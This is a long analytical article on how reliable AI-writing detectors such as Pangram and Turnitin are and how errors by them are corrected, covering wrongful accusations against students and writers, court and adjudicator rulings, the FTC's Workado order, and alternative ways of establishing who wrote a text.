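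A partial flag is weaker evidence for the critics than a complete one. In Isley and colleagues' test on old admissions essays, Pangram made far more errors when "mixed" results counted as flags. The foundation examined evidence unavailable to any detector, but its statement doesn't describe the drafts of any individual story, and it had its judges' reputation to protect. Outsiders have a detector's results and a review whose details are undisclosed, so they cannot settle who or what wrote the stories.

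The same dispute recurred in October 2026, when the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the $13,000 Caine Prize for African Writing. Pangram flagged almost all of his winning story, "The Blue Fighter", which Kundizeza says is entirely his own work. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) quotes a critic who thought the story had "all the personality of a chatbot". That opinion is little additional evidence of AI use if Pangram flagged the story for the same features of the prose.

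**Newspaper articles.** CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) reports that University of Maryland researchers, working with Pangram employees, ran Pangram's detector on 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers. The detector flagged more than 9% as containing AI text. The researchers put individual results in a public database. James Taranto of The Wall Street Journal then retested three opinion pieces from his own newspaper, and Requarth quotes his findings.

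| Author | Researchers' database | Taranto's retest | Author's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum | Mixed | 100% human | Checks grammar with ChatGPT but doesn't paste its text |
| Spencer | AI | 44% AI, 56% human | Doesn't use AI |
| Saphier | Mixed | 100% AI | Sometimes pasted in AI-edited text, but has stopped |

All three results changed. Pangram may have updated its model in the meantime, or the researchers may have processed slightly different copies of the articles. Either explanation would be innocent, but Spencer's name would still be in a database next to a label that Pangram no longer gave.

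Jenna Russell, who led the study, said that it reported overall trends, not accusations against individuals. Errors matter less in an overall estimate. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the detector would wrongly flag about 17 of the 186,000 articles, which hardly affects an estimate of 9%. The number of wrongly flagged articles is probably higher because the study also counted articles that were only partly AI-written, and each error could still lead to an author being wrongly accused. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-founded a publication about digital deception, told the Reuters Institute that Pangram was probably solid at scale but that he was extremely worried about its use in individual cases.

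Spero nevertheless used it that way in February 2026, when he publicly accused a Guardian journalist of producing nine fully AI-generated articles in two weeks. Requarth contrasts this with a technical report Spero co-wrote two years earlier, which strongly discouraged treating the classifier as the sole arbiter of academic integrity. Requarth at first also doubted that detectors could judge single texts at all. He corrected this in April after consulting independent computer scientists, but he still objects to the public accusations, which help sell the company's product.

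An accuser can choose which part of a text to test. In July 2026, someone accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI to write a year-old essay, citing a section of about 300 words that Pangram had classed as 100% AI with high confidence. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) reports that he got the same result for the section, but that Pangram classed the whole essay of about 5,000 words as 100% human, also with high confidence. When he split the section into smaller pieces, Pangram classed those as human too.

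A detector could miss a short AI passage in a long human essay, so the contradiction doesn't prove that deBoer wrote the section. But it shows that a single score is incomplete evidence unless people know what else the accuser tested. A writer with 600 essays of that length has published about 10,000 passages of 300 words. Even at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, someone who tested them all should expect about one false flag, and could post it without mentioning the other 9,999 results.

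**Substack.** Substack, where deBoer publishes his newsletter, introduced a Pangram scan on 21 July 2026, two days after his complaint. Readers can scan any post or comment of more than 100 words published after that date to see how much of it Pangram classes as AI-generated, according to Axios' *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans* (2026).

Several writers called the feature a witch hunt. Some use AI openly and don't want a label that makes their work look dishonest, while others don't use it and fear a false flag. Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter, warned in 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’* that one false accusation could damage a writer's reputation almost irreversibly. Substack replied that it doesn't prohibit or penalise AI-assisted writing and that scores don't affect how it recommends posts. Writers can check drafts, explain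 their methods in a "How I make this" statement, disable detection on a post, and report and remove a scan they believe is mistaken.

A Substack writer can remove a false flag without producing any drafts. Few universities offer accused students anything as generous. But writers who used AI can remove a flag too, so a missing score is hard to interpret. Readers can still paste the post into Pangram's website and publish the result elsewhere.

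### From score to sanction

In most of the student cases, the consequence came before any investigation. Quarterman, Olmsted, Burrell and Sahib each found a zero and then had to ask about it. The Commerce students received incomplete grades, and ACU withheld results while it investigated. Such measures can immediately harm a student applying for jobs or law school, even if the institution considers them provisional. Hachette reached its decision in only a day, and Ballard had no comparable procedure for contesting it.

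The accused person then had to supply the evidence, although the accuser had started with little more than a detector's percentage score. Students most often cleared themselves with the version history that Google Docs had saved automatically. Honest students whose software kept only the latest version would have had a harder time. Some accusers investigated a flag only by consulting another detector or asking the student to explain the first one's result.

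Olmsted and Madeleine defended themselves successfully, but Olmsted was still left with a warning and Madeleine had lost months. People who have never been accused now change their writing too. Nathan Mendoza, a chemical engineering student in San Diego, told Davalos and Yin that he spends most of his time on an assignment rewording it so that GPTZero won't flag it, and that he thinks the changes make it worse. According to The Week, the journalist Alex Kirshner runs his articles through Pangram before publication and has rewritten sentences so that it would classify them as human-written.

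Nobody can estimate from these cases how common wrongful findings are. Reporters look for people with a good, documented story, so the published cases overrepresent students who kept records and won. Some people who publicly deny using AI are presumably lying, which would make wrongful accusations look more common than they are. Undercounting is harder to notice, because a student who wrote an essay honestly, kept no drafts and accepted the zero is unlikely to appear in a newspaper, and the university will have recorded a confirmed breach.

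## Whether hearings, courts and regulators correct the errors

Universities commonly decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, which means asking whether misconduct is more likely than not. American institutions call this standard the preponderance of the evidence. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews students' complaints against universities in England and Wales, applies it in its guidance on AI cases. The OIA's *Casework note* also places the burden of proof on the university, so a student doesn't have to disprove the accusation.

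### Why a score is not a probability of guilt

A Turnitin score of 84% can look like more than enough to meet a 50% standard, but it measures a share of sentences, not the chance of guilt. A panel has to start from how likely AI use was before the flag and then ask how much the flag changes that. With base rate b, detection rate d and false positive rate f, the odds that a flagged essay is AI-generated are

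$$\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{d}{f}$$

Suppose 10% of essays are AI-written, and a detector flags 85% of those and 1% of honest essays. A flag is then 85 times as likely for an AI-written essay as for an honest one, so it raises the probability that the essay is AI-written from 10% to 90%, which easily meets the more-likely-than-not standard. But if the accused student's writing style leads the detector to flag 10% of their honest essays, a flag is only 8.5 times as likely for an AI-written essay, and the probability is 49%, just short of the standard.

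Other evidence changes the odds in the same way. If 80% of honest students could produce a convincing version history, but only 10% of those who used AI could, then producing one divides the odds that a student used AI by 8.

| Probability that the essay is AI-generated | Student with a 1% false positive rate | Student with a 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flag | 10% | 10% |
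| After the flag | 90% | 49% |
| After the flag and a convincing version history | 54% | 11% |

No panel has these numbers for a real student, and the calculation assumes that the flag and the version history are independent evidence. But it shows why a panel that looks only at the score can get the wrong answer even with a good detector. It also shows why a student's earlier false flags matter, since they suggest that the student belongs in the right-hand column.

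Courts and outside adjudicators generally ask whether the university followed its rules and had a reasonable basis for its decision, rather than deciding again whether the student used AI. They can therefore uphold a wrong finding if the procedure was fair, or overturn a correct one because the procedure was unfair.

### Newby v. Adelphi University

Orion Newby, who is autistic, enrolled at Adelphi University in New York in August 2024 and joined its support programme for students with autism and similar conditions. In November he submitted a world history essay after working on it with a tutor from the programme. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero, met him and then reported him for using AI. Judge Marber's later ruling in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026) records that Oelze's report cited a Turnitin score of 100% and recommended a three-hour course on academic integrity. According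 to Newsday, Oelze also wrote that the essay didn't have the voice he associated with Newby or any other college student.

Oelze reported that Newby admitted at their meeting to using Grammarly, while Newby said he had told Oelze about a tutor's help with grammar. In a written response the same day, Newby denied using AI. His parents had run the essay through ZeroGPT and Grammarly's detector, and he reported that both gave a 0% chance of AI writing.

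On 3 December Michael LaCombe, Adelphi's academic integrity officer, notified Newby that he was responsible for a violation and had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days. The next day Oelze wrote to Newby that he had expected LaCombe's team to reach its own decision, but "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". He suggested Newby reply that AI had not written the essay. Newby appealed, and LaCombe rejected the appeal two days later, writing that a group of faculty had found Oelze's evidence sufficient.

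Newby sued in July 2025, using a New York procedure for challenging administrative decisions. The case went to the state's Supreme Court in Nassau County, which despite its name is a trial court. New York courts give private universities broad discretion over discipline and intervene only if a university acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules. On 28 January 2026 Marber annulled the finding and the rejection of the appeal, for these reasons:

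- LaCombe's decisions depended on Oelze's accusation, and Oelze's email undermined it. Marber held that this left the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason".
- Adelphi's code of conduct entitled Newby to an adviser of his choice, and he didn't get one. Adelphi argued that only its separate academic integrity code applied, but Marber found nothing in the conduct code that exempted plagiarism cases.
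- The conduct code also promised a meaningful opportunity to be heard and a decision based on a preponderance of the information. LaCombe had not considered the results from the two other detectors.
- LaCombe decided both the case and the appeal, which deprived Newby of any meaningful right to appeal.

She ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record and cancel the sanction. Newby had also asked for his tuition and costs, but she denied every request that her order did not specifically address.

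Marber did not rule on whether Turnitin is accurate or on who wrote the essay. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court found Newby had not used AI to cheat, but Marber's decision contains no such finding. The decision also doesn't support keeping detectors out of misconduct cases, since she criticized LaCombe for ignoring the results of two of them. Those results were weak evidence anyway, because a detector that misses a lot of AI text will clear many essays that a chatbot wrote. A 0% score means little unless the panel knows how often the tool misses AI text.

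The reason based on the email is the least convincing, because Oelze criticised the procedure and encouraged Newby to contest the finding but didn't write that he had changed his mind about the essay. The other defects are clearer. A university could easily fix them by allowing an adviser, recording why it rejected the student's evidence and having someone else decide the appeal, but it could still find an innocent student responsible.

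### The University of Minnesota and Haishan Yang

Haishan Yang, a third-year doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota, got a much fuller hearing than Newby but lost. In August 2024 he took an eight-hour exam that allowed course materials but no AI. The four faculty members who graded it suspected he had used ChatGPT. According to *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), a summary by the law firm LCW, they thought his answers were unlike his earlier writing and contained ideas not covered in class. They also ran the questions through ChatGPT and found examples and phrasing nearly identical to his, including some exact matches.

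Yang denied the accusation in a 35-page response and chose a formal hearing, where an advocate represented him and both sides questioned witnesses. *Order of Dismissal* (McKenzie, 2025) records that the panel voted five to zero against him and expelled him. He lost his student immigration status along with his place.

*U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the panel relied on the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, irrelevant sources and missing citations in Yang's answers, and inconsistencies in his testimony. The panel did not rely on AI-detection evidence, although the university had introduced an AI-probability score over Yang's objection.

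A finding made without a detector isn't necessarily more reliable. The admissions officers Isley and colleagues tested often disagreed with GPTZero, and they probably suspected many honest applicants. The similarity between Yang's answers and ChatGPT's is also hard to weigh, because competent answers to the same technical question will share ideas and standard phrases whoever wrote them. A panel therefore needs to know how closely other candidates' answers match ChatGPT's. Long exact matches would be much stronger evidence than shared examples. Yang's advocate tried to challenge the comparison by generating new ChatGPT answers during the hearing, but the chair stopped the demonstration because the panel did not create new evidence.

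Yang has since lost in several places:

- In May 2025 McKenzie, a state administrative law judge, dismissed his complaint that the university had mishandled his data. She had no power to review the expulsion itself.
- In October 2025 a federal court dismissed his civil rights suit, in which he sought more than $4 million and reinstatement. It found that he had received notice, representation and a chance to present evidence. LCW describes the dismissal as "without prejudice", which would let him file again, but Mealey's' *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student’s AI Cheating Case* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed one of his claims with prejudice, which would bar him from refiling that one.
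- On 2 February 2026 the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion, finding that substantial evidence supported the panel's decision.

Some of his other lawsuits were still open in February, as Brown reports.

Adelphi lost to Newby because of how it handled the accusation. Turnitin's reliability played no part in Marber's reasons, and she would have had much less reason to intervene if Newby had received a hearing like Yang's, even with the same 100% score. *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes Newby as a student who succeeded where the university had used a detector to help determine guilt. A university might conclude from this description that a finding is safer in court if it rests on faculty judgment, but Marber's reasons don't support that.

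### Lawsuits that remain open

As of June 2026, GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), compiled by a company that sells essay help, listed six American lawsuits by students or parents. Newby's was the only clear win for a student. Yang lost, and a high-school student in Hingham, Massachusetts, has lost so far. His parents asked a federal court to raise his grade and remove a detention from his record, but the court refused in November 2024 because the school had reasonably concluded that he broke its rules. The other three cases were pending, and no court had ruled that using a detector was unlawful.

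The Yale University case shows that a student suspected of using AI can be punished for something else. Thierry Rignol took a four-hour exam in Yale's executive MBA programme in spring 2024. A teaching assistant picked out his exam from 72, partly because it was unusually long, and a professor ran it through GPTZero, which flagged likely AI use in several answers. Yale repeatedly asked him for the Microsoft Word file behind his PDF. At his hearing in November, he explained that he had used Apple Pages instead of Word, and he supplied the Pages file an hour after the hearing.

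The committee then asked to examine his laptop, and he asked whether the following week would work. That evening it found him liable for "not being forthcoming", and Yale suspended him for a year, according to eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026). The committee had not yet decided whether he had used AI. Later that month it found that he had broken the exam rules and gave him an F. A judge has reasonably asked why a cooperative person wouldn't have just replied that he used Pages. Still, the suspension could stand even if GPTZero was wrong, because it punished his conduct during the investigation.

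Rignol sued Yale in February 2025. The judge refused to let him sue anonymously and denied an injunction (Poets & Quants, *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student’s AI-Linked Suspension*). In November she paused the exchange of evidence while she considered Yale's request to dismiss the case (Steele, 2025, *Yale Wins Discovery Pause In Student's AI Cheating Suit*). By August 2026 the case had 125 docket entries and was still far from trial.

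Rignol also claims discrimination, arguing that GPTZero is biased against non-native speakers of English. The two other pending cases on GradPilot's list also rely on civil-rights law. A University of Michigan student with anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder alleges that her instructor mistook her formal style for AI. She says the instructor gave a chatbot her outline and treated the resemblance between its output and her essay as proof. If so, the test was badly flawed, because two essays written from the same outline will resemble each other. Her case does not involve a commercial detector. A court denied her an injunction in May 2026.

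In Palo Alto, California, a father sued his son's school district the same month over an essay that Turnitin had scored at 76%. He alleges sex and national-origin discrimination, and claims that Turnitin flagged boys in the class far more often than girls. That difference alone can't show that the detector is biased, because more boys may have used AI. He would need to compare the false positive rates for boys and girls, which requires essays known to be human-written. Non-native English speakers and disabled students who sue would face the same difficulty.

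### The adjudicator's case summaries

Students in England and Wales can take a complaint to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) instead of suing. The OIA examines whether the university treated the student fairly and reached a reasonable decision, and can recommend that the university reconsider the case. It published six summaries of AI cases on 15 July 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*.

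| Complaint | Main evidence of AI use | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic student given a zero | Detector flag and comparison with other essays | Justified | The university didn't share all its evidence or properly consider the student's planning |
| International student given a zero | Turnitin flag, then an oral exam | Justified | The university shared no evidence beforehand and relied on the oral exam alone |
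| International student required to retake a module | Turnitin flag, then an oral exam | Partly justified | The university didn't show what supported the AI finding, but reasonably found collusion |
| Postgraduate student who failed a module | Turnitin flag and false references | Settled | The university hadn't explained why it rejected the student's drafts and sources |
| Student given a zero for a dissertation | The student's own admission | Not justified | The university followed its procedures and considered a range of evidence |
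| MBA student unhappy with feedback | A detector result that the student used against the marker | Not justified | The university could reasonably trust the marker's account over the detector |

The autistic student in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* told the university that its detector had also flagged another of their essays, which the university had accepted as their own work. This was important evidence that the software might be misjudging their style. The panel read the disputed essay closely and didn't rely on the score alone, but it compared the essay with earlier work that it hadn't shown the student. When the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct.

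The international student who received a zero pointed out that the oral exam took place long after the submission. The OIA also objected that the examiners had tested the student's knowledge of the subject without asking how they had worked on the assignment. The university then rejected the appeal without seriously considering the student's explanation that they had used Grammarly and thought it was allowed.

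In the collusion case, the panel claimed that the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase texts. The OIA checked the transcript and found that the student had described using Google to look up synonyms. Without a full transcript, the student would have struggled to disprove the supposed admission. The university had also failed to ask for notes and drafts, which its own procedures required, or to consider whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for a non-native speaker.

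The postgraduate student accused of inventing references said they had recorded some incorrectly, and they supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The OIA was concerned that the university hadn't explained why it found this evidence unpersuasive, and the university offered to reconsider. The OIA didn't decide whether the student's explanation was true.

The dissertation student had told examiners about using AI but hadn't declared it on the submission form. The OIA accepted the penalty, partly because the student had already learned the rules through an earlier misconduct case. In the MBA case, the university argued that detectors don't give conclusive results, and the OIA agreed that they can be unreliable. A university that argues this when a student accuses a marker can't reasonably treat a detector result as conclusive against a student.

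In all four cases that began with a detector flag, the university had rejected the student's internal appeal before the OIA intervened. These cases show that internal appeals can miss basic faults, such as undisclosed evidence or a misquoted student, that an outsider finds by reading the file. The OIA chose the cases to illustrate its guidance, so they don't indicate how often internal appeals fail.

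### The order against Workado

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, challenged a detector company's accuracy claim in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025). Workado had advertised its detector as more than 98% accurate on text from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for this figure, and that the underlying model was trained to classify academic writing although Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing content. In testing, the model correctly classified only about 53% of non-academic AI-generated text.

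When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, one of its directors said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". That comparison is fair only if the detector also flagged about half of human-written text. A detector that catches 53% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text would miss a lot of AI text, but its flags would still be useful evidence. The 53% figure doesn't measure how often Workado's product wrongly flagged human writing.

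Workado was formerly called Content at Scale, the name of the detector that labelled every document as human-written in a 2023 test by Weber-Wulff and colleagues. A detector that does this misleads its buyers, but it doesn't flag honest writers' work as AI-generated.

The FTC voted three to none to approve the final order, and MLex's *US FTC gives final approval to consent order with Workado* (2025) dates the approval to 28 August. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it already has reliable evidence that is recent enough to support them. It must keep the evidence, describe it on its website within a day of making the claim, and email eligible customers about the settlement. Most of the order lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost the company up to $53,088.

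The order's requirement for recent evidence is valuable because a detector's accuracy can fall when a new language model comes out. But the order binds only Workado, which settled before any court had tested the allegations. It sets no maximum error rate and doesn't compensate anyone the software wrongly flagged. It also leaves universities free to punish students based on an accurately advertised detector.

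### How many errors these procedures can reach

A fair first hearing can correct an error before it leads to a penalty, as Washington State's boards may have done when they rejected a third of their AI cases. Later stages can correct errors only for students who pursue them. Suppose a university wrongly finds 100 students responsible, 20 of them appeal and half of the appeals succeed. A 50% success rate would make the appeals look effective, but 90 of the 100 wrong findings would stand. The real proportions are unknown, but the OIA reports that it still receives few complaints about AI, even though students' representatives and universities tell it that AI cases are increasing.

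The OIA suggests that students may be less likely to complain when the penalty is light. But a light penalty can leave a record that makes the next accusation much more serious. Newby only had to attend a workshop, but a second finding could have led to his suspension or expulsion. If detectors wrongly flag some writers more often than others, a student who accepts an undeserved warning to avoid trouble is also more likely than most to be wrongly flagged again.

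Newby's family spent a six-figure sum on legal costs to remove that risk, his mother told Newsday. Few families could afford this. The court ruled more than 14 months after he received the zero. A student who sues also risks making the accusation public, as Rignol found when the judge refused him anonymity. The cases that reach court therefore come disproportionately from people with money or a lot to lose, so their success rate is a poor guide to how many accusations are wrong.

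Outside reviewers are also no better able than the university to find out who wrote an essay. They can find procedural faults such as undisclosed evidence, a conflict of interest or a decision without reasons, and correcting these sometimes exposes a mistaken accusation, as it did for the autistic student in the OIA's case. But if a panel listens to a student, considers all the evidence and still believes a detector's false flag, a court has little reason to intervene.

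A university could learn from its corrections by recording which detector led to each AI case, what other evidence the panel had and whether an appeal succeeded. Some universities don't keep a count of such cases. When asked for one, the University of East Anglia replied in *FOI_25-148 Academic misconduct and misuse of artificial intelligence* that the division responsible doesn't routinely record AI cases separately from other academic misconduct.

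## Other ways to establish who wrote a text

A panel that disregards a detector's score still has to decide who wrote the essay. It can examine how the text was written, ask skilled readers, question the student or rely on work done under supervision. Each method can also mislead the panel, and each takes time, costs money or intrudes on privacy.

### Process records

Google Docs saves dated versions of a document and links each change to an account. A panel can see when a paragraph appeared and how it changed, but not where the words came from. An authorship log such as Grammarly Authorship, which a student switches on before starting, also tracks typing and pasting in programs including Google Docs and Microsoft Word. Its report separates text the student typed from text the student pasted in or generated with AI.

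Version histories helped clear William Quarterman at UC Davis and Leigh Burrell in Houston. They are especially useful to people whose style misleads detectors, because formulaic writing can have as convincing a version history as any other writing.

Goldbach, whose company Mentafy sells software that documents the writing process, argues that a history of confused drafts and rebuilt arguments is the one thing a paraphrasing tool can't fake. Goldbach is right about paraphrasing tools, but a student can still fake the history by retyping a chatbot's essay or having an AI agent simulate the drafting.

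Making a history easier to stage also hurts honest students, because their real histories become weaker evidence. In the earlier example, 80% of honest students and 10% of those who used AI could produce a convincing history, so producing one divided the odds of AI use by 8. If half of the AI users could stage one, producing a convincing history would divide the odds by only 1.6.

A missing history is harder to interpret because some honest students write by hand, dictate, or paste a finished draft from another program. With the original figures, 20% of honest students and 90% of AI users have no convincing history, so its absence multiplies the odds of AI use by 4.5. If 60% of honest students had none, its absence would multiply the odds by only 1.5. Telling students in advance to keep a history makes a missing one more informative, but it also gives cheaters time to fake one.

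Goldbach says he wants drafts to serve as evidence, not surveillance. But a log has to cover the whole writing process to be convincing, so it also shows when a student works and every sentence they discarded. *What does it actually mean to secure an assessment?*, a post for HERDSA, an Australasian society of higher education researchers, describes identity checks that go as far as biometrics and keystroke patterns. It warns that surveillance and time limits could do the most damage to fairness and trust.

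### Expert human readers

Some people can recognise AI text about as well as the best detectors. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid freelancers to judge whether a person or AI wrote each of 300 English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as National Geographic. Language models wrote the other half to match the titles and subtitles of the published articles, and also paraphrased or disguised some of the AI-written ones.

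Five readers who often used language models for writing and editing judged all 300 articles. Their majority vote was wrong about only one, an AI-generated article that they judged to be human-written.

| Reader | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | Worst false positive rate in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 23.3% |
| Reader 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 30.0% |
| Reader 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 6.7% |
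| Reader 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 13.3% |
| Reader 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| Majority of the five | 99.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Pangram | 98.0% | 2.0% | 6.7% |

The vote did so well because the readers mostly made different mistakes. If their false flags were independent, at least three of the five would wrongly flag only about 1 human article in 900. But there were only 150 human articles, so the majority vote's actual false positive rate could still be as high as 2%. A single reader is much less reliable. Reader 2 wrongly flagged 9 of the 30 human articles in one batch. Reader 3 caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% of those written by o1-pro, which OpenAI released during the study.

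Ordinary teachers may not match even these individual results. Russell and colleagues also tested four people who rarely or never used language models for writing. These four caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. They expected people to write more grammatically than AI does, when the opposite is true. They also treated uncommon words and a neutral tone as signs of AI. A teacher who did the same would suspect students for writing carefully and formally.

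A teacher who uses ChatGPT every day might do better, but five freelancers are too few to establish that. All five were native English speakers judging professional journalism, so their results may not apply to student essays, especially those by English learners. The admissions officers in the study of application essays often disagreed with GPTZero. Training may not help. Gray Mytton of NCFE, a British awarding body, told FE Week that a report on AI misuse in assessments had found that training markers to spot AI text can increase false positives.

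The freelancers earned $2 per article, so a panel of five costs $10 for a short text. A university could afford that in disputed cases, but it would first have to test its readers on essays of known authorship. Readers can also explain their decisions and mark the phrases that influenced them, which gives the student something specific to answer. But the most common clue was "AI vocabulary" such as "crucial" and "vibrant", which honest students also use.

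### Conversation and oral examination

A follow-up interview tests whether a student understands an essay, but not directly whether they wrote it. A student can study a chatbot's essay until they can discuss it fluently, and a student who wrote their own may have forgotten the details. Asking about the writing process, such as why the student dropped a source or changed the argument, tests authorship more directly than asking about the subject.

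Suppose 90% of honest students can explain their essay in an interview, but only 40% of those who had AI write it can. Failing then multiplies the odds of AI use by 6. If nerves reduce the honest students' success rate to 70% in some group, failing only doubles the odds. An examiner who sees a student stumble may not know which success rate applies. A university could estimate both rates by interviewing volunteers about essays they had written under supervision some weeks earlier.

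Wonkhe's *Now that’s what I call The Secret Life of Students 2026* describes a hypothetical case that the higher education news site put to English regulators. Amara, an international postgraduate with dyslexia, uses software, paid for by her disability allowance, that suggests rewordings. A detector gives her dissertation a score of 67%. Four months after submitting it, she has to attend an oral examination without having seen the detector's report, and she struggles to recall her sources. The detector could be right about some of the wording, since software may have suggested it, but her poor memory of the sources would still be weak evidence of who did the research.

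As Goldbach points out, oral exams favour quick thinkers who speak comfortably over slow thinkers who write well. Students working in a second language have to understand the question and reply at once, without the time and dictionary they had for the essay. An early meeting, with the essay and notes on the table, would reduce these risks. Sending the questions in advance would help too, but it would also help students who didn't write the essay.

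### Supervised assessment

The University of Sydney has stopped trying to establish who wrote a take-home essay. *The Sydney Assessment Framework* divides all assessment into two types. Secure assessments measure what students have learned. They are supervised in person, and the examiner decides whether to allow AI. Open assessments help students learn, and the university accepts that it can't ban or restrict AI in them. It deliberately chose only two types so that no open task would depend on students obeying a partial ban that nobody can enforce.

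Secure assessment can take forms other than a written exam. A student can prepare a presentation with AI as an open task, then answer live questions about it as a separate, secure task. Every student answers questions, so nobody has to be under suspicion first, and the examiner can assess what the student knows without deciding who wrote the slides. The University of Melbourne's *Secure assessment* also includes substantial projects that students complete under sustained supervision with regular checks, which allows for research too long to fit in an exam.

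Universities disagree about online supervision. The University of Sydney's *TL;DR* lists online oral exams among the assessments at risk from AI, and the university presented case studies of AI assistance in these exams at a staff meeting in April 2025. ACU's *What are secure assessments?* counts supervision online or by software as secure. Melbourne is considering recorded digital observation but says it needs further work.

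In-person supervision is expensive in large courses. Questioning 500 students for 15 minutes each takes 125 hours, not counting marking or rescheduling. In 2024 the University of Sydney received more than 2.2 million submissions. Its students sat about 220,000 final exams and 67,000 tests during the semester, which together equal only about 13% of the number of submissions. Supervisors also have to control smart glasses, rings and earpieces. The university acknowledges that secure assessments are costly, inconvenient and intrusive, so it wants to hold them at milestones in a degree instead of in every course. With fewer secure tasks, more depends on each one. A final written exam at Sydney counts for 30% to 60% of the mark, so illness or panic on one day can considerably harm a student's result.

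Exams and live oral assessments are difficult to use in online courses because they assume that students can turn up at a set time. The HERDSA post is by a teacher of health workers who study around shifts and caring duties in several time zones, many of whom have never visited the campus. It favours collecting partly secured evidence from many tasks across the degree. It also describes "Voice-First Written Assessment", in which students first explain their thinking under observation and then develop it into a text with AI. The examiner interviews only those whose final text doesn't plausibly follow from the first stage. The post acknowledges that the most robust methods are hard to run at scale with existing resources.

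### The Office for Students research

England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, reached similar conclusions in November 2026. From June to September, it and Advance HE had asked students and staff, mostly at English institutions, how they were dealing with AI. The two organisations reported that detectors "do not consistently and reliably identify AI use", and warned that students can often complete unsupervised assessments with AI.

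In *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI in education*, McVitty (2026) writes that the researchers used round tables, workshops, "listening events" and interviews. They did not run new tests of detectors, so the report doesn't show how often Pangram or Turnitin is wrong.

It finds that students are often unclear about whether and how they may use AI, and that institutions usually can't establish conclusively whether someone followed the policy. This finding doesn't depend on any detector's accuracy. Fleming and Harrison-Graves cite a survey in which 94% of students used generative AI in assessed work. When nearly everyone uses AI for something, proof that a student used it is weak evidence that they broke a rule.

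The report recommends accessible and robust assessment, and describes secure methods as often the most effective. It also supports tasks in which students use AI as graduates would at work, provided the tasks still measure the student's own knowledge and skills. According to a Financial Times story summarised by ifeng, Josh Fleming, the regulator's strategy director, said that detection software was not reliable enough for disciplinary use and that universities should design assessments in which cheating isn't an option. Universities that fail to prevent misuse could face fines.

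The Guardian summarised the advice as a return to traditional exams. Rust (2026) objects in *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* that the report uses the word "traditional" only once, in a passage about Melbourne's range of secure methods. The distinction matters because an exam can establish who did the work and still test the wrong skills, as a provost objects in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams 'the worst thing we could do'* (2026). McVitty accepts the regulator's principles but complains that universities have little money to carry them out and need more practical examples.

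### Combining evidence in a hearing

Until universities redesign their assessments, panels will have to weigh imperfect evidence about unsupervised essays. Washington State University's *Academic Integrity Best Practices for Instructors* lists seven kinds, with sample findings, and says that no single item should be expected to stand alone. Honest work could produce any of them:

| Evidence | A possible innocent explanation | Does it depend on the prose? |
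|---|---|---|
| Differences from earlier work | The student improved or had a tutor | Yes |
| Unexplained shifts in perspective, tense, style or font | Careless editing | Mostly |
| Inability to explain the work | Nerves, or a long delay | No |
| Large blocks of text appearing at once | The student drafted elsewhere | No |
| Invented or misdescribed sources | Poor notes, at least for small errors | No |
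| Ideas from outside the course | Wider reading | Partly |
| Admissions or inconsistent statements | A misunderstood question, or pressure | No |

Some items on the list are weaker evidence than they appear. In one sample finding, a paper switches from first to third person without explanation. That could happen when a student pastes AI text into a draft, but people also make this mistake in their own writing. In another, the board questions who wrote a paper partly because the student's appeal didn't explain the paper's unfamiliar theories, which comes close to making the student prove their innocence.

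The procedure does include useful safeguards. Instructors must try to meet the student before reporting a case, and the board reverses their finding if they don't supply documents it requests. Washington State University's *Detecting and Reporting Misconduct Related to Generative AI* also warns that detectors' false positives and misses limit the weight a report can carry.

The number of items matters less than whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Let A mean that AI wrote the essay and H that the student did. The odds after two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂, are

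$$\frac{P(A)}{P(H)}\times\frac{P(E_1\mid A)}{P(E_1\mid H)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid A,E_1)}{P(E_2\mid H,E_1)}$$

The last factor measures how much the second piece of evidence adds when the panel already has the first. With the detector and base rate from the earlier examples, an essay that is flagged once has a 90% probability of being written by AI. If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged it, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, the probability would rise to 99.9%.

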